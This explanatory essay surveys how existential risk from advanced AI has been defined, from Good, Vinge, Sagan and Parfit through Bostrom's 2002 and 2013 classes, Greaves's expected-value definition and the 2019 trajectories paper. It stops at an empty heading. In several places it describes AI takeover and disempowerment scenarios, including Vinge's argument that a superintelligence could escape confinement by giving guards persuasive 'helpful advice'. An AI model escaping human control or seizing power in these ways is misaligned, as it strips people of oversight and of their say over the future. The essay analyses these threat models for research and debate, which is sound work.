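# Catastrophe and technological transformation as two framings of existential risk from advanced AI

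## What the two framings mean

Existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI ends humanity, or leaves it alive but permanently cut off from most of the good future it could have had. Two imagined futures show how broad this definition is. In the deadly future, an AI system kills most people on Earth and the survivors struggle to get by. In the comfortable future, nobody is killed and everyone has a home, good food, medical care and as much leisure as they like, but AI systems run the economy and the state, and humans have permanently lost all say over what happens.

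Researchers take both futures seriously. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) studies an even worse version of the deadly future, in which language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) do something like take over the world and kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a version of the comfortable future, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction.

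The catastrophe framing of AI risk consists of questions about damage: how many people die, whether the survivors can feed themselves, and whether they ever rebuild. These questions suit the deadly future but barely apply to the comfortable one, where there is no damage of that kind to measure. Assessing the comfortable future requires the questions of the transformation framing: what course civilisation is now on, whether anyone can still change it, and whether that course is good.

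### Trajectories and their four classes

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, sorted civilisation's possible futures into four classes, two of which, catastrophe and technological transformation, give the framings their names. A trajectory is the path civilisation takes over the whole time it could exist. It can be drawn as a curve showing how some measure of civilisation, such as population, economic output or quality of life, changes over time. They deliberately left the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled because the right measure depends partly on one's ethics. The choice of measure matters a lot for AI, because in a comfortable future the curves for population, wealth and health might all rise for centuries while a curve for human influence drops to zero and stays there.

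The four classes are these:

- A *status quo trajectory* is a future broadly similar to the present, with no radical change in civilisation's state or in its underlying trends. The United Nations' projections of world population in 2100, which run from about 9.5 to 13.5 billion, would all fit.
- A *catastrophe trajectory* is a future in which one or more events cause significant harm to civilisation. The harm can go as far as extinction, or it can be a sub-extinction catastrophe, which some people survive.
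- A *technological transformation trajectory* is a future in which radical technological breakthroughs put civilisation on a fundamentally different course. The new course can be good or bad.
- An *astronomical trajectory* is a future in which civilisation expands beyond Earth into space.

The paper is about everything that could happen to civilisation, including asteroids, nuclear war, ice ages, farming after a collapse and the settling of other planets. AI gets only one short subsection, next to nanotechnology and biotechnology, and a few remarks elsewhere. Readers who want to apply the classes to AI in detail have to work out most of the application themselves.

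The paper defines "human civilisation" as any civilisation that traces back to the people alive now, including one led by machines that humans or their descendants built. One odd consequence is that a world full of AI systems with no humans in it could count as human civilisation continuing.

Baum and colleagues also accept that one scenario can fall in several classes. In their example, a technological breakthrough could lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space. An AI that far outstrips its makers and then kills them would be both a radical breakthrough and a catastrophe. The line between transformation and the status quo is also unclear, because the status quo already includes a good deal of technological progress. Baum and colleagues reserve "transformation" for something more profound but don't specify how profound. Given this overlap and vagueness, catastrophe and transformation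 work better as two sets of questions to ask about a scenario than as categories for sorting scenarios.

### Existential risk is wider than extinction

Probably the most cited definition of existential risk is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which defines it as a risk that threatens to bring Earth-originating intelligent life to a premature end, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. Another philosopher, Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't need to mention extinction separately, because it would also destroy humanity's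 potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reproduces Ord's explanation that "humanity" is not meant to exclude other animals, the environment or whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*.

Why not just talk about extinction? An older paper of Bostrom's, *Existential risks* (2002), has a helpful comparison with a single person, for whom death is one terminal outcome and a life sentence in prison is another. The prisoner is alive and may be in good health, but the life the prisoner hoped to lead is gone. For humanity as a whole, Greaves gives three cases:

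- a war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced technology never comes back;
- a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to hold the whole world permanently;
- climate change extreme enough to shrink, for good, the number of people Earth can support.

Ord sorts such cases by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with civilisation intact but little or no value. This permanence is usually called lock-in, which means that values, institutions or a distribution of power have become effectively impossible to change.

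Under these definitions, the comfortable future, in which nobody dies, may well be an existential catastrophe, while the deadly future, in which most people die, may not be. The deadly future would be the worst event in history, but if the survivors rebuild, humanity's long-term potential may remain more or less intact.

### When a transformation is an existential catastrophe

A radical change of course can be good. Greaves lists the Industrial Revolution as a plausible "existential eucatastrophe" and "friendly" advanced AI as a possible future one. The term comes from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt and means an event that raises the expected value of the future about as much as an existential catastrophe would lower it.

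A transformation counts as an existential catastrophe only if it permanently forfeits most of the value the future could have had. Bostrom calls this flawed realisation. Humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning powers of production and control over nature close to the feasible maximum, but does so in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that the future contains only a small part of its potential value, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix it later. Both conditions must hold, so fifty dreadful years followed by recovery would not qualify, and neither would a permanent arrangement that is only slightly worse than the best one. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines replace biological minds but are not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy its enormous wealth.

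How much is "most"? Greaves turns the question into an inequality. Let $V$ be the value of the future, $C$ the event in question, and $X$ the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. Then $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E[V \mid C] > \alpha\,\big(E[V] - E[V \mid X]\big)$$

where $E$ stands for expected value (the average over possible futures, weighted by how probable they are) and $\alpha$ is some large fraction. In words, $C$ has to cost more than a fraction $\alpha$ of what extinction would cost. Greaves suggests 90% for $\alpha$ and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. Put the expected value of the future at 100, and its value after extinction at 0. With $\alpha$ at 90%, an event qualifies if it pushes the expected value below 10. With $\alpha$ at 50% the line is at 50, which lets in a great many more transformations. (Greaves ends up leaning towards a variant that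 considers only what $C$ would *cause*, so that discovering a catastrophe does not itself count as one.)

The same scale helps when a loss might not be permanent. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. If "potential" meant the best future still possible, the dictatorship would not reduce it, because people could still overthrow the regime. But if life under the dictatorship is worth next to nothing, the expected value has fallen from 100 to about 1, and it seems perverse not to call that an existential catastrophe.

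The comfortable future is permanent by assumption, but whether it forfeits most of the future's value is much harder to say. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI (AI that reliably does what is good for people) could be a very good outcome, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. Greaves goes further, claiming that even a takeover by AI systems without feelings, with humans extinct, need not be an existential catastrophe if those systems go on to create vast numbers of beings with good lives. Many people will find that hard to accept, and anyone who thinks self-government is a large part of what makes a human future worth having will reject both claims.

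Bostrom acknowledges that extinction is a purely descriptive matter, while flawed realisation requires a value judgement. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of a comfortable future and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe, and more facts about the AI systems would not necessarily settle their disagreement.

### AGI, superintelligence and AI takeover

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with advanced ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI whose intelligence greatly exceeds that of humans. Both terms describe ability rather than power. Baum and colleagues distinguish the two by using "superpowerful" for AI with a much greater capacity than humans to change the world. A highly intelligent system that can only answer mathematicians' questions may have little effect outside mathematics. Sienicki and Sienicki point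 out that a much narrower system can do serious harm if it sits at a critical point in an important process.

AI takeover means that one or more AI systems gain control of the world, so that humans can no longer decide their own fate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes it as a loss of control "to AI systems themselves", which excludes a dictator who uses AI as a tool. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) gives a similar definition, in which the AI systems must actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. That definition does not cover a world that AI has made too complicated for anyone to understand or steer, even though humans in that world have also lost power.

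Bales also distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a decent life, with things such as food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The comfortable future involves complete disenfranchisement but apparently no incapacitation, which makes it much harder to judge than the deadly one.

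Many writers call the same worry "loss of control", but that phrase is also ambiguous. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, losing control of an AI system differs from losing the ability to steer the world, though people often assume that the first leads to the second. Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. Because control comes in degrees, there may be no single moment when humanity loses it.

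### Speed, end state and value

Arguments about AI risk often fail to separate three questions: how fast the change comes, what state it ends in, and how good that state is. They are easy to confuse because each familiar scenario combines answers to all three. In one, an AI strikes overnight and everyone dies, which is terrible. In another, humans lose influence over decades and end up comfortable but powerless, and people disagree about how bad that is.

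These answers can also be combined in other ways. Baum and colleagues treat speed as a separate variable, since nuclear war can wreck civilisation quickly and global warming can do it slowly, and both are catastrophes. An AI takeover could happen overnight and leave everybody comfortable. The slow route, which Kulveit and colleagues examined in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), could end in real harm to people as well as a loss of influence. Outcomes in which humans are no longer in charge can also differ in value. Bales remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it.

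Sienicki and Sienicki give a piece of bookkeeping that shows what goes missing when people do not separate the routes from the end states. Let $K$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and let $Z$ be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Let $Q$ be the chance of avoiding all three once the catastrophe has happened. Then

$$P(Z) = P(K)\,(1 - Q) + P(Z \text{ without } K).$$

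In a made-up example, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance that humanity would recover from it, so the existential risk from catastrophe is 2%. If there is also a 5% chance that humanity ends up permanently disempowered without a catastrophe, the total risk is 7%. An estimate that counted only catastrophes would be 2% and would leave out the future in which people are comfortable but permanently disempowered.

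A published estimate may not allow this kind of split. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability of extinction "or similar disempowerment" from AI, and the median answer was 10%. That figure combines the two outcomes, and "similar" leaves open how bad a disempowerment has to be to count.

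## Extinction, the singularity and the first classifications of existential risk, 1965 to 2013

For much of the twentieth century, human extinction and superhuman machines were separate subjects with different writers. Those who worried about extinction were thinking of nuclear war, and asked how much humanity would lose if nobody survived. Writers on superhuman machines asked what would become of a society that built something cleverer than itself. Nick Bostrom brought the two subjects together in 2002, and many later arguments about what counts as an existential catastrophe stem from how he combined them.

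### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The fear that machines might take over is almost as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the remark in a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI.

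The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, explained how machines might pull ahead. His argument has only a few steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
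4. Those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people ever need to make, as long as it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three steps are nearly true by definition, but step 4 is not, because even for a machine that can improve on human designs, each further improvement may be harder than the last. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink like this, and Good's definition does not guarantee them.

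Good had already considered what would happen if the condition at the end of step 5 failed. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Yet the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

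In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI or by other routes, including large computer networks that "wake up", very intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected a sudden break, by analogy with the rise of humans. Natural selection solves problems slowly, by trying things out in the real world, while humans can imagine what would happen and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such simulations much faster again would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals, and it could create more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge called this event the singularity because existing models of the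 future would stop working there.

Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage, he argued, that a country that bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also doubted that a superintelligent machine could be confined. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it could do a year of thinking in about half a minute of their time, and over several such years it could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

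Vinge suggested that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility. He asked readers to think of the ways humans treat animals. Minds about as capable as ours might survive as components of larger systems, some with a single-minded dedication that would look like mental illness today. Even the best version, in which people might live for ever and merge their minds with others, troubled him. He concluded that such an era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". If he was right, people could establish what course civilisation is on but not whether that course is good.

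Vinge also described a world in which the singularity never came. Computer hardware would become very powerful and then level off, because people could not automate the design work needed to improve it further. This would probably seem like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Bostrom later classified a very similar future as an existential catastrophe.

### Nuclear war and the lost future

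*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's short history of the field, traces ideas about natural causes of human extinction back to the later nineteenth century. But it was nuclear weapons that led philosophers and scientists to ask exactly why extinction would be so bad.

In a 1983 *Foreign Affairs* essay on nuclear war and the climate, the astronomer Carl Sagan took the view that nearly all of the loss from human extinction would be the people who would never be born. He assumed a steady population, lifetimes of about a century and another ten million years of survival (a typical span for a successful species), and arrived at some 500 trillion future people. By that measure, extinction would be about a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed several hundred million people, compared with perhaps ten times worse if only deaths in the war were counted.

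A year later the philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point in a passage that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

Parfit based his comparison on the future that extinction would prevent. Counting only deaths would reverse it, because in a population of 8 billion the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and the total war kills only 80 million more. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people at a time can live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, at least $10^{16}$ lives of normal length are still to come.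 Those lives remain possible after the 99% war but not after the total war.

Parfit's conclusion holds only if the survivors are reasonably likely to recover. If the remaining 80 million people never rebuild, and their descendants die out after a few thousand years, the 99% war also eliminates nearly all of humanity's future, and the large gap between the two wars disappears. Whether they would recover is mainly an empirical question about farming, disease and resources.

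If extinction is so bad mainly because it destroys the future, then anything else that destroys as much of the future should be about as bad, even if nobody dies. Neither writer needed this point for his argument about nuclear war. Vinge had described other ways the future could be destroyed, though he did not compare their value with that of the outcomes Parfit considered.

### Bostrom's four classes of 2002

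Bostrom's paper *Existential risks* covers both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He graded risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserved the term "existential" for those that are both global and "terminal". For an individual, a terminal outcome could be a life sentence as well as death. This broad definition let him list nuclear war and harmful superintelligence together, along with asteroids, engineered viruses and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down.

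His four classes take their names partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In their definitions, "posthumanity" means a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater abilities than ours.

- In a *bang*, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. Bostrom's AI example is a superintelligence that someone asks to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked.
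- In a *crunch*, human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity, for example because resources have run out or because a stable world government has stopped technological progress.
- In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. Most of the AI scenarios are here. A superintelligence may take over and carry out faulty goals, or a small group may control the first superintelligence and impose its own values on the world. A third possibility is that an uploaded human mind, running on a computer, improves itself faster than anyone else can and rearranges the world to suit itself.
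- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

In the AI whimper, machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them could be very fast. Some would spend part of their resources on what Bostrom calls "hobbies", activities that we value but that bring no economic advantage, while others would spend everything on competing. If property rights were almost perfectly secure, the hobbyists would keep what they had, though their share of the total would shrink. Without such security they would die out. Society could protect them by taxing their competitors, but it would then lose ground to societies that didn't. Bostrom concluded that the only solution might be a "singleton", a world with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.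 His argument doesn't require any AI system to seize power, and it is an early relative of today's worry about gradual disempowerment.

Badly programmed superintelligence appears in this scheme as both a bang and a shriek, so the classes sort outcomes, and the same programming mistake could lead to either. A bang requires the end of Earth-originating intelligent life, but a superintelligence built by humans would itself be intelligent and from Earth. If it survived after killing all humans, the strict definition would make the outcome a shriek, although Bostrom evidently thought that killing all humans was enough for a bang.

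A footnote discusses another awkward case, a superintelligence that holds humanity back for ever. Bostrom asks whether this could count as a "whimper", but the note belongs to his list of crunches and the reasoning fits a crunch much better. If the machine is too limited to be a form of posthumanity, then humanity has got stuck. If it is more capable than that, posthumanity has arrived in a poor form, and the outcome is a shriek.

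Bostrom made his probability estimates without a model and mostly offered a rough ordering "to provide a basis for further discussion". Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth out of eleven bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the end of the simulation. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, gave shrieks a "substantial probability", and considered it a mistake to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%. Like Good, he also wanted superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology, and because humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence itself at some point anyway.

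### The four classes of 2013

By 2013 Bostrom had replaced posthumanity with technological maturity as the basis for classifying existential risks. The new classes depend on whether humanity reaches maturity and on what happens once it does. The matches in the last two columns of this table are approximate.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 | Nearest framing |
|---|---|---|---|
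| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | Bang | Catastrophe |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch | Catastrophe if civilisation collapses, neither if it levels off |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but can achieve only a small part of the possible value | Shriek and some whimpers | Transformation |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently loses them | Other whimpers | Transformation, then ruin |

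Permanent stagnation comes in three kinds. In an unrecovered collapse, civilisation loses much of its technology and never recovers it. In a recurrent collapse, civilisation keeps rebuilding and falling again. Bostrom found this hard to explain, because the cause would have to be strong enough to bring down all of civilisation each time, despite whatever people had learned, yet too weak to kill everyone. Both of these are catastrophes in the ordinary sense. In the third kind, plateauing, progress levels off permanently, perhaps somewhat above today's level, which need not involve any collapse or suffering. In the terms of the 2019 paper, a plateau looks most like a status quo trajectory, so an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense can be neither a catastrophe trajectory nor a technological transformation.

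Flawed realisation has two versions. Either humanity never puts its mature technology to good use, as in the unconscious machine civilisation, or it starts well but in a way that is bound to degenerate. The second version is more or less what Bostrom called a whimper in 2002, and his examples include a split into warring factions and harmful competition among many machine intelligences. Subsequent ruination covers bad luck after a good start, most plausibly an attack by aliens. Bostrom thought that people today could ignore it for practical purposes, because they can do little about it beyond getting the start right.

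Bostrom's classification may treat an AI killing everyone as a transformation gone wrong rather than as human extinction, though most people would call it the clearest catastrophe there could be. By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, and by "intelligent" he means capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. An AI civilisation could have all of these capacities. If it killed every human and went on to reach technological maturity, the outcome would be a flawed realisation or, if the machines went on to create enough value, possibly no existential catastrophe at all.

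### Beckstead's trajectories

Behind Bostrom's concern with these four classes is what philosophers call the astronomical waste argument, after the title of a paper he published in 2003. Because the future could be so large, even a tiny reduction in existential risk has a huge expected value. Take the figure of $10^{16}$ future lives on Earth and lower the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is $10^{-8}$. The expected gain is

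$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}$$

or a hundred million lives. If descendants settle space and live as software, Bostrom's estimate rises to $10^{52}$ lives of ordinary length. From this he drew the rule that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead (2013) accepted most of this but thought the argument supported a broader conclusion. He reasoned that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically large. Some actions can be expected to change its course by an amount that is "not ridiculously small", and he counted an improvement of one part in a million as large enough. He concluded that what matters most is doing what is best for the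 general trajectory along which our descendants develop.

Avoiding existential catastrophe is only one way to improve that trajectory. If a future without catastrophe is worth 100, removing a 1% risk of extinction adds 1 to the future's expected value. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values would also add 1 if the effect lasted and made the whole future 1% better. The large numbers multiply both gains equally, so they are no reason to prefer reducing existential risk.

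Beckstead's trajectories closely resemble those in the 2019 paper, though he pictured a collection of graphs, one each for wealth, happiness, science and other measures. He distinguished changing the trajectory from moving along it faster. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so a little later, so Edison mainly sped things up. The US Constitution could easily have been different and is now hard to alter, so its drafting changed the trajectory. In this sense, preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change, and losing a much-loved species of dolphin is a very small one.

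How much the adjustment matters depends on how the values of possible futures are distributed. If nearly all futures are either close to the best or close to worthless, improving the trajectory mostly means avoiding existential catastrophe, and Bostrom's narrower target leaves out little. It leaves out a great deal if futures are spread evenly between those extremes. For example, raising the value of the future from 60 to 70 averts no existential catastrophe by any usual definition, but it is worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by ten percentage points in a world whose future would otherwise be worth 100. The values that people build into powerful AI systems could make differences of this size if those values become locked in.

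Beckstead still called work on existential risk potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, because it makes sense even for people who know very little about that future. Smaller trajectory changes are much harder to plan. For example, nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of the life of Jesus. Beckstead therefore suspected that the best ways to bring about good changes were broad and indirect, such as improving education, science and political systems. He said that his arguments were highly speculative and that he did not have great confidence in his thesis.

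In the same year, Timothy Maher and Seth Baum took up the question that Parfit's comparison had left open, whether survivors would rebuild. They pointed out that most research on global catastrophes dealt with prevention and neglected the survivors, who might live in small, isolated communities without trade. Their paper is the direct forerunner of the 2019 one, which had Baum as lead author and analyses recovery in more detail.

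### Whose idea of progress?

In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected to how these definitions had developed. They argued that the field's central concepts came from a "techno-utopian" approach that combined transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits) with utilitarian ethics and a strong concern for the far future. Few people hold this combination of views, so a definition that relies on it is not a neutral starting point for studying risks to everybody.

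Much in Bostrom's own texts supports the objection. In *Existential risks* he wrote that a failure to develop technological civilisation would, by his definition, be an existential disaster. The 2013 paper adds that permanently closing off the chance to transform human biology might be an existential catastrophe in itself. If humanity peacefully decided to keep roughly its present technology, and a billion people at a time lived well on Earth for the next billion years, there would be $10^{16}$ good lives, as many as in Bostrom's estimate for Earth. Many people would regard that as a triumph, but under the 2013 classification it would be permanent stagnation. Beard and Torres also describe the first wave of existential risk research as built on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview.

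(There is also a quite different complaint about what the definition excludes. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar unnecessarily high, so that violence on a planetary scale counts for less if humanity as a whole survives it.)

Part of Bostrom's answer is that people with very different ethical views have reasons to avoid existential catastrophe. Some see humanity's future as a shared project that deserves loyalty, and others feel a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. These are convincing reasons to avoid extinction, but much less convincing reasons to avoid the peaceful billion years, because the project and the inheritance would both continue.

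Bostrom's argument from uncertainty is stronger. We may be badly confused about what is valuable, he writes, so we should keep our options open and improve our ability to choose between them. He imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose something that only looked like the best possible future. Someone with no enthusiasm for transhumanism can accept this and agree that a permanent ban on further technology would be a serious loss, because later generations might have good reasons to want it. But the same reasoning counts equally against irreversible technological change, and Bostrom's description of the state that humanity should aim for includes "far greater technological capabilities". The argument supports keeping technology available, but it does not show that a society that could develop further and never wants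 to has suffered a catastrophe.

A better reply is to remove technology from the definition, as Greaves does by defining existential catastrophe in terms of the permanent loss of expected value. People can then use whatever account of value they think correct. Someone who adds up the value of all lives, and gives even a 1% chance to Bostrom's $10^{52}$, will conclude that stopping at $10^{16}$ is an existential catastrophe because it loses almost all the expected value. Someone who thinks humanity should hope for no more than a good life on one planet will conclude that nothing has gone wrong. Their disagreement is now plainly about ethics, whereas a definition based on "maturity" settled it in advance. Greaves's definition does not answer the other part of Cremer and Kemp's complaint, about who chooses the values when researchers apply the definition.

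### What "existential catastrophe" can mean

Greaves reaches her definition by testing earlier versions against cases that are useful for thinking about AI. She begins with extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only *premature* extinction can count. It also doesn't matter in itself whether our successors belong to the same species or live on the same planet. Her best definition in terms of extinction is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. If machines without feelings replaced all humans, this definition would count it as extinction, while Bostrom would call it a flawed realisation. But no definition in terms of extinction includes a permanent global dictatorship, so she moves on to the loss of value.

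One option is to define an existential catastrophe as any event that in fact leads to the loss of most of the future's value. Helping somebody across the road would then count if it slightly altered who met whom and who was born, and this led a century later to a dictator taking permanent control of the world. Greaves finds that "arguably a little strange", though not obviously wrong. Defining a catastrophe as a loss of *expected* value avoids the problem, since nobody could have predicted the dictator from the road crossing.

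Expected value also raises a difficulty, which Greaves illustrates with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and powerful AI makes its rule permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes for a successful uprising. If a free future is worth 100 and life under the dictators next to nothing, people who give the uprising a 50% chance would value the future at about 50. When someone leaks the truth, that value drops almost to zero. The leak would therefore count as an existential catastrophe if the term covers any event that makes the future look drastically worse once people learn of it. But the leak only reveals damage done by the takeover, so Greaves leans towards counting only what an event would cause.

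Greaves's requirement that the loss be permanent excludes another strange case, in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, but it is over by 2200. Greaves leaves out such cases to concentrate on realistic ones, and accepts that this narrows the definition.

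A more serious limitation is that Greaves measures every catastrophe against extinction, which not everybody agrees would be terrible. On some views in population ethics, the absence of future people is no great loss. Other views give so much weight to suffering, or to the harm that humans do to animals, that extinction might even be an improvement. Greaves acknowledges that her definition picks out very bad events only if extinction is very bad. If extinction is hardly bad at all, a trivial setback can be nearly as bad and so meet her definition. Anyone who holds such a view needs a different benchmark, and she leaves open what it should be.

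Greaves also considers how existential catastrophes relate to their opposites, existential eucatastrophes. Suppose the future is worth 100 if the transition to advanced AI goes well and 5 if it goes badly. If people give each outcome a 50% chance, the expected value is 52.5. A bad transition would reduce that by about 90% and a good one would increase it by about 90%, so lowering the risk of the catastrophe and raising the chance of the eucatastrophe are the same task. If people are 99% confident that the transition will go well, the expected value is 99.05. A bad transition would still be an existential catastrophe, but a good one would add less than 1%.

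## Catastrophe trajectories in the 2019 paper: extinction, survival and recovery

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* grew out of a discussion that Seth Baum led on 9 September 2017 at a workshop on existential risk at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The fourteen people who wrote the paper included two economists, a political scientist, a computer scientist, and the workshop's hosts, Olle Häggström and Anders Sandberg. The journal *Foresight* published it in 2019. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that Baum directed, reports that the paper won an award for outstanding paper the following year.

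Each of the four classes of trajectory comes from a different scholarly tradition. The status quo class comes from demographers, economists and sustainability researchers, who extrapolate current trends, usually a few decades ahead. Catastrophe trajectories come from research on global disasters and their aftermath. Technological transformation comes from futures studies and writing on the singularity, and expansion into space comes from astrobiology. As far as Baum and colleagues knew, nobody had combined these into one study of where civilisation might go. Their analysis of catastrophe is the most detailed of the four.

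### Why the status quo probably won't last

Baum and colleagues doubt that civilisation can stay roughly as it is. At the latest, the status quo will end when the ageing Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, a few hundred million to a few billion years from now. The record of mass extinctions suggests that a catastrophe would occur long before then. Technology and society are also changing so quickly that another major transformation, like those brought by farming and then industry, seems likely relatively soon.

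These reasons apply to very different timescales. Over a long enough period, even a tiny yearly chance of leaving the status quo makes leaving it almost certain. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 each year (an invented figure), the probability of still being in the status quo would be about 1 in 22,000 after 100,000 years, but 99% after a century. Anyone who expects the status quo to end within a lifetime has to rely on the argument from rapid technological change, which is much less certain than the ageing of the Sun.

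Baum and colleagues admit that they may be underestimating how durable the status quo is. Civilisation could be very resilient, and radical technologies could prove hard to develop. But they think it is at least as easy to overestimate its durability, because people who have lived in only one kind of world may see it as sturdier than it is.

### Who survives

Extinction is the simplest catastrophe to draw on a graph, since population, economic output and quality of life all fall to zero. A footnote allows for one exception, in which automated machines keep the economy running after everyone is dead, though Baum and colleagues thought existing technology was not automated enough for that. A physics experiment that went wrong badly enough might kill everyone at once, but it is hard to be sure that most other disasters would cause extinction. Asteroids, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war could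 all block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, but some people might live on stored food, or on food produced from biomass or fossil fuels. Baum and colleagues were persuaded by Tonn and MacGregor's earlier finding that extinction is difficult to reach without a single decisive event.

The survivors' fate depends first on food and water. Most people today get both from systems that other people run. If those systems fail, subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers, who are now among the world's poorest people, may fare best, along with anyone who has a well-stocked bunker. The internet might be gone, but many libraries have books that would help survivors purify water and grow crops.

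The survivors must then produce further generations. Conservation biologists use the term "minimum viable population" for the smallest isolated group with a high chance, generally above 90%, of lasting many generations. Estimates for humans range from 150 to 40,000, and some researchers doubt any fixed number exists. Some genetic studies suggest that humanity once shrank to between 1,000 and 3,000 people, and bands of perhaps only 70 may have first settled the Americas and Polynesia. In a favourable environment, such as a purpose-built refuge, 100 to 500 people might therefore be enough.

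These figures apply only to survivors who can reach one another. If 10,000 survivors are split evenly among a hundred isolated bunkers, each group has 100 members, fewer than the lowest of the general estimates. Epidemics, storms or fighting could still destroy a genetically viable group. A few hundred people on a remote island could last for many generations, but probably not for many thousands of years. Survivors on a continent have a better chance because they have room to multiply.

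### Why industry is harder to recover than agriculture

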